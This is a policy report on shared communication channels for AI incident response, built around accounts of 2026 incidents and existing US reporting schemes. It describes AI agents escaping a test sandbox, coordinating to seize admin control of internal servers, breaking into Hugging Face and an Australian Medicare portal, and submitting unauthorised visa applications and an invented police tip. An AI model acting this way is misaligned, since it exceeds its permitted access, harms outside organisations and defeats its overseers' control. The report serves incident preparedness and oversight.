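# Shared communication channels for responding to AI incidents: what developers and governments need to agree in advance

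## What is a shared incident channel?

A shared incident channel is the set of people, rules and technical systems that organisations agree on in advance so that they can communicate and act together during an incident. It can include a telephone line staffed day and night, a standard form, or a contract clause that lets a company hand over its logs without first consulting its lawyers.

A shared incident channel is for incidents in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens serious harm. Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages and logging in to other computers. They sometimes do this for long periods with little human supervision. "Developer" here means a company that trains advanced models and controls access to them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research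 organisation RAND warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced models could disrupt essential services across whole infrastructure networks, and proposed emergency protocols to limit the damage.

In the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026), President Trump told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and does not change statutes, contracts or earlier documents. An "SI incident" in a federal document is therefore an AI incident, and "AI" below covers both terms.

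### Who knows what, and who can act

The developer has the record of the agent's behaviour: the instructions it received, the tools it used, the commands it sent and often the written reasoning that came before them. The developer can also stop the agent, pause others like it and preserve the evidence. US agencies recommended all three steps in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's summary of their guidance. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that developers see what their agents said or called, but only the organisation on the receiving end sees what those calls did. For example, a developer's log may show that an agent sent a command to cancel an appointment and that the other system accepted it, but not whether a backup restored the entry or whether the patient was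 due in surgery that morning.

A cloud provider rents out the computers on which either side, or both, may run its systems. Wiley Rein's *Updates To NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus On Cloud Services* (2026) reports that draft guidance for federal systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, makes such providers responsible for the underlying infrastructure and for issuing access tokens, the digital passes that let a user or program into a service. A provider can cancel a misused token, and its logs may show where else someone used it. How much more it can do varies by customer. In MeriTalk's *Defense Officials Urge Agencies to Define Responsibilities Before Cloud Modernization*, officials said that the split of duties depends on the type of service a customer buys, and that many agencies had moved to the cloud without understanding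 this.

The affected organisation owns the systems where the harm occurs. Its staff know which systems they can switch off without endangering anyone, and its audit logs provide evidence not written by the agent. The organisation also has to remove any access the agent gained inside those systems, because the developer can cancel only the credentials it controls. Yet the affected organisation may be the last to hear about the incident. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, so a late warning can arrive after the logs have been deleted.

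Government starts with neither record, but it has reach and legal power. It can investigate crimes, warn organisations that the developer has never heard of, and notice when reports from separate companies describe the same problem. It can do these things only after someone tells it what has happened.

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, who raised two difficulties that make the division of knowledge worse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an agent can use several tools and connected services, so isolating a single machine may not contain it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that agent failures may also unfold faster than human responders can react. Responders who first have to work out whom to call lose some of the little time they have. The division of labour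 is still unsettled. NIST's November announcement of the workshop's findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers (organisations that put a model to use) and users as a matter for future work.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who call for better communication about AI risk can mean different activities. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to exchange some safety information, distinguished three of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

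Information sharing is the continuing and usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about risks. For example, a developer might tell its competitors about a new way of tricking models before anyone has done harm with it. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, generally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it, often under time pressure and with important facts missing. The Forum compares them as follows.

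| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
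| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that mix sharing, reporting and response. It says companies will share less if joining a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report. It also says that if legislators assume a duty to report creates an ability to respond, authorities will receive notices that nobody can act on. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in the first warning, but the second is sound regardless of who makes it.

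A shared incident channel is mainly for incident response, although information sharing can build the trust it relies on and a report can be what opens it. The Frontier Model Forum's account needs some changes to fit this purpose. Its table lists no government among the actors in a response (the accompanying text includes agencies in serious cases), and it assigns the lead to the "affected developer". That fits a company whose model has been stolen. But when a developer's own agent has broken into another organisation's system, the people with the most to lose work outside the developer and may never have dealt with it. Everyone involved then needs to speak as well as listen. The Forum's slides for the NIST workshop, dated two days after the brief, did describe incident response as two-way or many-way.

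### Why a mailbox is not a response channel

A leak at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, illustrates the gap between receiving a report and responding to it. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's own cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Valadon wrote to a contractor and tried CISA's platform for reporting software flaws, which is meant for flaws that affect the wider community, not for problems at CISA itself. The agency learned of the leak on 15 May 2026, when a journalist asked about it. In a post-mortem quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), CISA officials conceded that the reporting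 channels "were not well defined".

CISA's difficulties continued after the message got through. It had no playbook for an incident in the cloud or on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and had to write one during the incident. Replacing the keys took longer than its staff had expected, partly because the agency's systems connect with those of federal and industry partners. No AI agent was involved, but the lesson also applies to AI incidents. With a perfect mailbox, CISA would have received the news sooner but would still have had no plan for responding.

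In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge a researcher's report ideally within two or three business days. That is sensible for a product flaw but far too slow for an AI agent active inside somebody's network. Responding to one requires a person on duty who has the authority to act, can check that the caller is genuine, and knows whom to call next.

### Control incidents and near-misses

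NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, defined control incidents and near-misses on 16 October 2026 in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A control incident (an "SI control incident" in the guidance) occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

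A near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A plausible example is a case where an agent finds a working password for an outside system but its operator stops it before it logs in.

In an ordinary cyber incident, the computer system is the target. The US statute covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, as well as any violation or imminent threat of violation of law or security policy. In a control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA put it, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But the agencies also give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, in which an agent moves machinery, contacts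 outsiders or makes payments without authority. A channel staffed only by network-security specialists would be poorly equipped to handle those cases.

The definition deliberately excludes some incidents. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The term also does not cover a person who uses a model to do harm. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) had proposed a broader scheme in *AI Incident Management*. It separates incidents in which AI is the object, such as the theft of a model, from incidents in which AI is the subject, through malfunction or misuse. Their examples of misuse include a criminal who gets a model's help in making a bioweapon, which could need the same urgent calls between a developer and a government as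 a control incident.

These categories are of limited help in the first hour. Investigators may not know until long after the emergency whether anyone instructed the agent to act as it did. The victim has to deal with an intruder either way, and a channel that opened only for confirmed control incidents would open too late, so the exact label is better left for the formal report.

### An invented case: the hospital booking system

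The following case is invented. At 02:10 on a weekday, an engineer on night duty at an AI developer finds that an agent under evaluation has used a cloud provider's credentials and reached a hospital group's booking system. The developer's log shows that the agent opened appointment records and sent commands to the system. The engineer cannot tell from the log how the agent obtained the credentials, whether it changed or copied any records, or whether other agents in the evaluation have done the same. The hospital group, whose clinics open at 08:00, has no contract with the developer and has noticed nothing.

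The hospital group has a cyber incident whether or not someone directed the agent to do this. If nobody did, the developer also has a control incident. The engineer first calls whoever at the developer can halt the evaluation. That person must decide whether to stop one agent or all similar ones, and how to preserve the evidence in the process. Calls to people outside the developer come after that.

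| Who receives the call | What they must decide |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Whether to cancel the credentials at once, which other customers are at risk, and whether cancelling will cut off the hospital group |
| Hospital group | Whether to take the booking system offline, whether clinics can open with paper lists, and which records to check first |
| National cyber agency (in the US, CISA) | Whether other organisations are in danger, whom to warn, and whether to offer technical help |
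| Law enforcement | Whether to open an investigation, and what evidence to ask the others to keep |
| Health authority | Whether patient care is at risk beyond this hospital group |
| Other developers | Whether their agents run in a similar set-up, and whether to pause them |

The decisions depend on one another. If the developer only stops the agent, the credentials remain valid. If the provider cancels them immediately, the booking system may go down just as the hospital's staff begin to examine it. If the staff wipe and rebuild the system, they may destroy the best evidence of what the agent did. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking live systems and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. In the hospital case, three organisations need compatible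 answers to those questions.

The engineer also has to find a phone number at the hospital group that somebody answers at night. Whoever answers must then decide whether to believe a stranger who says an AI agent is in the booking system and asks for technical details, which is much how a fraudster might begin.

### Four requirements

A channel for these calls would have to meet four requirements. One is interoperability, meaning that separate organisations can exchange messages and act on them without improvising translations or seeking new permissions. If the developer tells the hospital group that the agent is "contained", both need to know whether that means only that the program has been stopped or also that its credentials have been cancelled. Even the name of the technology could cause confusion, since Mondaq raises the possibility that federal usage may now drift from the term "AI"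 used in industry standards and state laws.

The channel also needs surge capacity, meaning extra staff, bandwidth, computing power or expertise that its members can bring in quickly when demand rises above normal. In the invented case, the engineer knows of one victim, but if the same credentials open the systems of two hundred customers, the developer would have to make two hundred such calls before morning, and the cyber agency may get as many requests for help.

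A shared channel also needs rules on who may join, what each member can see and how members keep impostors out. The hospital group, for example, needs to know which records the agent accessed, but it doesn't need the developer's trade secrets. A full description of how the agent escaped could help an attacker as much as a defender.

Finally, the terms have to suit both companies and public agencies, which work under different legal and commercial limits. A developer's lawyers may worry that a frank account given during an incident will later be used in a lawsuit. An official on night duty may lack the authority to promise confidentiality, or to order anything until a superior is available. If the terms suit only one side, the other is likely to stay off the call or say little on it.

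## How did word travel in the AI incidents of 2026?

In the invented hospital case, the developer's engineer notices the intrusion the same night and starts making calls. In three real incidents that came to light in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took between nine days and several months to discover what their agents had done. The incidents were a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, a breach of an Australian government health portal, and a batch of unintended visa applications to the US State Department. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed before the developer did.

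### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in an environment its staff had tried to seal off from the internet. On 8 July some of the agents escaped this environment and searched Hugging Face for material to help with the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Two independent research firms published their own reports the same day, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

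Hugging Face's staff found the break-in themselves. They use a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern in those alerts revealed the intruder, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, which doesn't give the date of the discovery. By 16 July the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff knew that an autonomous agent had attacked them but not whose it was, so they couldn't contact its developer.

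OpenAI learned of the incident and contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Apparently neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers and the same storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of comparing it. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement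 on 21 July.

It is unclear when Hugging Face's staff first saw the server address. If they had it by 17 July, they could have solved the case three days sooner by asking OpenAI directly. The break-in was over by then, but agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator control over a cluster of its cloud servers. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told any government in July. Its account of the initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no public agency.

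### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened earlier but came to light later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When it could not get the figures by ordinary means, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the breach.

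The fullest timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. It places the breach at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time. That was still 18 June in the United States, so many reports count one more day of delay than the table below.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It found the activity while searching billions of past agent runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. No one told Australia until 29 days later, at 2:42 am on 10 September, when the team emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" and explained how the model had used it to read internal files and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI wrote that it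 had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

Services Australia staff check the inbox once a day, and they reached the email at 2:12 pm on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The tabled documents show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian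 reporting.

OpenAI could reach the Australian government at a much higher level than a public inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, but apparently did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it since August, but it is unclear whether Altman had.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Canberra time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. In the preceding days, government staff had worried in their messages that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. OpenAI's agents had also reached other Australian bodies' systems, including a Victorian health reporting system and those of a state crime statistics bureau, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly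 casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI says it notified the organisations concerned, but the dates of the other notices are unclear.

### The visa applications

In a milder case, one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic's report of 9 October probably covers the same case without naming the agency. According to the summary in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.

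Sources disagree about the year in which an AI agent filed most of its 20 visa applications. The State Department counted 19 in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the August batch in 2025, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places it in 2026. If PJ Media, a partisan outlet, is right, more than a year passed before the department heard about most of the applications.

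Anthropic found the applications in late September, according to the White House. The company had been reviewing records of its models' behaviour since July. The first results appeared on 30 July in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The reviewers then searched for similarly severe cases in tests where models were deliberately given internet access. They turned to less severe cases only after that, so unwanted form submissions were among the last things they looked for.

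Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. On 9 October it contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit overseeing AI, which told all developers to report such incidents promptly. It is not clear from these accounts how the company contacted the department or whom it reached. The public learned of the applications on 9 October from the press and the department. Anthropic's report, published late that day, left out most names at the request of some of the organisations involved.

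The same report gives firmer dates for another case. On 18 July a Claude model invented a sighting related to an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a Philadelphia police tip form, but the police spam filter caught it. The police say that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told them on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to 8 October and reports that Anthropic had finished its technical checks by then. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine or ten to tell the police.

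### The delays side by side

The table gives Medicare dates in Canberra time. For the visa applications it gives ranges, because the State Department named only the months.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | One in May 2026; 19 in August, year disputed |
| Victim's own detection | By 16 July; exact day unknown | None | None known |
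| Developer's detection | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | By 12 August | Late September |
| Developer's notice to the affected party | 20 July; route unknown | 10 September, by email to a public inbox | 8 October; route unknown |
| Notice to government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement; from OpenAI, unknown | 10 September (Services Australia); 15 September (national cyber agency) | 8 October (State Department); 9 October (White House) |
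| Public disclosure | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September (prime minister) | 9 October |
| Event to developer's detection | 8 days (alert); 9 days (link to Hugging Face) | 54 days | 3–9 weeks if August 2026; over a year if August 2025; about 4–5 months for May |
| Developer's detection to notice | 1 day after the alert; same day as the link | 29 days | Roughly 8–17 days |
| Event to developer's notice | 9 days | 83 days | 38–68 days if August 2026; 403–433 if August 2025; 130–160 for May |
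| Event to public disclosure | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) | 97 days | One day longer than the row above |

### When the developer did not know

Most of the delay came before the developers knew what their agents had done. OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare breach for 54 of the 83 days before it sent its email. It learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim's public disclosure. On 20 July, nine days after that intrusion began, it found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it told Hugging Face the same day. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI in July, but a direct line to Canberra would not have, because it had nothing to report. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to the test. Victims can improve their detection too, and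 Albanese said the Australian investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

But better communication can also speed up detection. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its old records. Anthropic began its review after reading OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and then publicly urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Developers were learning about a new kind of failure from blog posts. A team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. A private warning to other developers then might have started those searches weeks earlier.

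Hugging Face also had traces of the attack that could have alerted OpenAI sooner. If it had been able to send them privately to every large developer on 16 July, OpenAI's security staff could have checked them against their own systems, which might have saved up to four days.

### When staff did not recognise what they were seeing

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents that were using an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the store, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the first intrusion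 at Hugging Face came four days later.

OpenAI's staff treated the July takeover as a software security problem, for which they had a routine. They told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw within a day. They had no equally quick routine for the more worrying discovery that agents were coordinating to exploit it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The company has since conceded that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

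Under the definition that US agencies published in October, the takeover of the store would probably count as a control incident, even though it harmed nobody outside OpenAI. That definition did not exist in July. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though European rules set a deadline of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. A shared channel could have helped only if its members had already agreed on a list of internal events that require a warning, and if the people on night duty knew that list. This failure caused less delay than the others, but it may have mattered most, because keeping the tests switched off after 5 July would probably have prevented the break-in.

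The Medicare email shows that a label can also slow the recipient's response. OpenAI presented the email as notice of a vulnerability, and Services Australia handled it as one. Its security chief alerted colleagues to "a potential vulnerability", and the team spent its first working days checking whether the flaw existed, even though the email said that a model had already used it to read internal files. A subject line announcing an intrusion by an AI agent might have got the email to the right people sooner.

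### When the caller did not have the right number

Services Australia has a security operations centre that works day and night, but OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. It is unclear whether OpenAI's security team knew of a better address, but OpenAI's chief executive was meeting the deputy prime minister, so the company could surely have found one.

The choice of inbox explains the 35 and a half hours before anyone opened the message, but less of the delay that followed. Services Australia took four more days to tell the Signals Directorate, and the news reached the prime minister's office only on about 19 September. Part of that time went on checking the flaw, and part on passing the news up through the government. A night-time number for the operations centre would have removed only the first day and a half of delay. Avoiding the rest would have required OpenAI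 to notify both agencies at once, or Services Australia to have a rule for passing on warnings before verifying the details.

Hugging Face had a harder problem, since no directory can help a victim who does not know which developer to look up. It sensibly told the police and the public, but it had no place to ask all the likely developers at once whether the agent was theirs.

### When the developer chose to wait

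OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

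Checking first is useful because a false alarm wastes the time of people who may be busy with real emergencies, and a wrong detail can send them to the wrong server. But Hugging Face warned people while it was still working out which customers and partners the break-in had affected. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the company later corrected the stated length of the attack, its description of the datasets and its account of which third parties were involved. The post judges that the first notice had the right level of certainty, and the later corrections do not seem to have done any harm.

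The wait in the Medicare case also left the portal exposed. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was still there, so anyone else who found it during those 29 days could have used it. The delay put evidence at risk too. If the agency kept its logs for 90 days, as organisations typically do, the logs for 19 June were due for deletion a week after OpenAI's email arrived, and would have been gone by the time Services Australia asked OpenAI for details. After a month of checking, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email, most of which it could presumably have written in August.

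Anthropic's waits were shorter and the stakes were lower. The visa applications were incomplete and the Philadelphia tip had gone to spam, so an extra week or two of checking probably did little damage. The Philadelphia police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Their complaint is fair, but most of the delay came before the tip was detected.

A channel can make it easier for developers to report incidents early, for example by giving them a form for unconfirmed reports, but it can't make a reluctant company use it. Even a direct question may not get such a company to share what it knows. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

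About 92 days passed between the Medicare breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. Only better detection could have shortened the first 54. OpenAI then spent 29 days checking, and the Australian government took another nine to pass the message upwards. A better channel could have shortened those 38 days, if OpenAI had been willing to use it.

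## Which channels exist now?

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to a public inbox for software flaws. If the portal had belonged to a US agency, the company could have chosen among several channels. CISA collects and shares information about cyberattacks through a partnership with industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange some safety information privately. NIST and the NSA invite voluntary reports about AI agents, and a White House task force is designing another reporting system. California and the EU require some reports by law. CISA's partnership comes closest to a shared incident channel, but it covers only cybersecurity. Most of the others either receive reports or handle problems that are not yet emergencies.

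### CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that government agencies and companies could plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how partners can use the JCDC for incidents and flaws that involve AI. CISA tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its page on the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

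A company can report to the JCDC by email, or by filling in an encrypted web form and then emailing its JCDC contact to say so. Organisations that are not partners can write to the same address. The playbook's checklist has nine headings, from how the sender detected the problem to what the sender has done about it. Among other things, CISA asks for the name and version of the AI model, the outside systems the model may have had direct access to, the number of people affected, and whether the sender has confirmed the information or only suspects it.

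On its general page for *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, CISA encourages organisations to report immediately with whatever they know and add the rest later. OpenAI did the opposite with the Medicare breach.

When a message arrives, CISA's staff sort and check it, combine it with other information and remove details that would identify the source. They may then pass it to companies, other US agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners. Its Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, a colour code, sets how widely recipients may share it. CISA can also find and warn victims, share tools for detecting the same attack, and coordinate action against the computers an attacker is using.

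Warning victims would be the most useful of these services in the hypothetical hospital case. If the stolen credentials gave access to the systems of two hundred customers, the developer's engineer could describe the problem once to CISA, and CISA could help to reach them.

But the playbook excludes "AI safety topics", which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. Organisations are supposed to handle those through their own procedures. CISA could use this process to help trace the intruder in the hospital's booking system, but not to help decide whether the clinics can safely open at 08:00. The process might not apply at all to an agent that moves machinery or makes payments without authority, unless the agent also broke into a computer system.

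The checklist is also designed for incidents with an attacker. It has entries for the attacker's identity, tools and attempts to cover tracks, and a developer could presumably enter its own model as the attacker. But it has no entry for whether anyone instructed the agent, or whether similar agents are still running, which is what other developers and potential victims would most want to know.

It is unclear whether anyone reads the JCDC's email at night. CISA has advertised a round-the-clock operations centre for years, but the playbook gives no telephone number and promises no response time. The channel's legal protections are also uncertain because they come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*.

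CISA created another forum in 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It brings infrastructure owners and government together in four types of council (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The councils are advisory. Members could use them to agree on contacts and procedures before an emergency, but the framework is not designed for running an emergency response.

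### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

Advanced models can find weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to stop companies and agencies from duplicating work on the same weaknesses. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and participation is voluntary. It is intended for AI companies, cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators such as banks and utilities.

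The White House has not published a list of the clearinghouse's participants. It describes them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says they include developers of open-source AI models but does not name any (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*).

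When a report arrives, Gold Eagle's software helps check that the flaw is real and remove duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws matter most and work on repairs.

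The people who receive reports through Gold Eagle also help to fix the problems, but it only covers software flaws. A developer could use it to report the weakness that its agent exploited in a government portal, but would need another channel to warn the agency that the agent had already accessed the portal.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI. The Forum hosts the exchange and has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

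Information must belong to one of three categories to qualify:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in advanced models, such as ways of bypassing a model's safeguards or corrupting its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including information about who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

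The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information: detecting threats, developing safer models, preparing incident response plans, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, improving monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. The permission for incident response covers working out procedures and countermeasures in advance. The Forum does not list warning an outside organisation that it may be a victim among the nine uses.

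That omission could matter because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also large cloud providers. If another member told one of them about an escaped agent, its security staff could look for the agent in the company's own systems. It is less clear whether they could alert CISA or a customer such as the hospital group without first asking the member that sent the information.

The events of 2026 raise doubts about how well the exchange works. The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May seems to fit the category that includes model autonomy, yet Anthropic, a fellow member, did not start its own review until OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly in July. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent no warning through the Forum or sent one that did not prompt Anthropic to act.

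The Forum reports that the agreement produced concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but gives no examples. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and planned to admit other AI companies. For now, the agreement mainly helps developers prepare for incidents and learn from one another.

### Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance containing ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The last three concern reporting, and the National Law Review's summary sets out whom a developer should tell.

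The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. It should give their responders timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. It should also make any legally required reports, including those to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily report the agent's behaviour to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). Finally, the developer should inform the public where appropriate.

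The voluntary report should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why. A normal cyber report might explain which password an intruder used and which server it reached. NIST and the NSA also want to know how an agent meant to look up spending figures came to break into a website. They accept reports of near-misses too. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such reports could show which controls repeatedly fail and which failures rarely lead to harm.

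These reports are better suited to learning than to emergencies. The agencies ask for them after the mandatory reports. It is unclear what the two offices do when a report arrives, whether they would warn other developers, or whether anyone is on duty at night. NIST writes standards and does not normally run emergency operations.

But the guidance does recommend that developers create channels for outsiders to report problems, which would help during an incident. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face in July only if it had first traced the attack to OpenAI, because the guidance asks each developer to open its own channel and does not create a single contact point for all of them.

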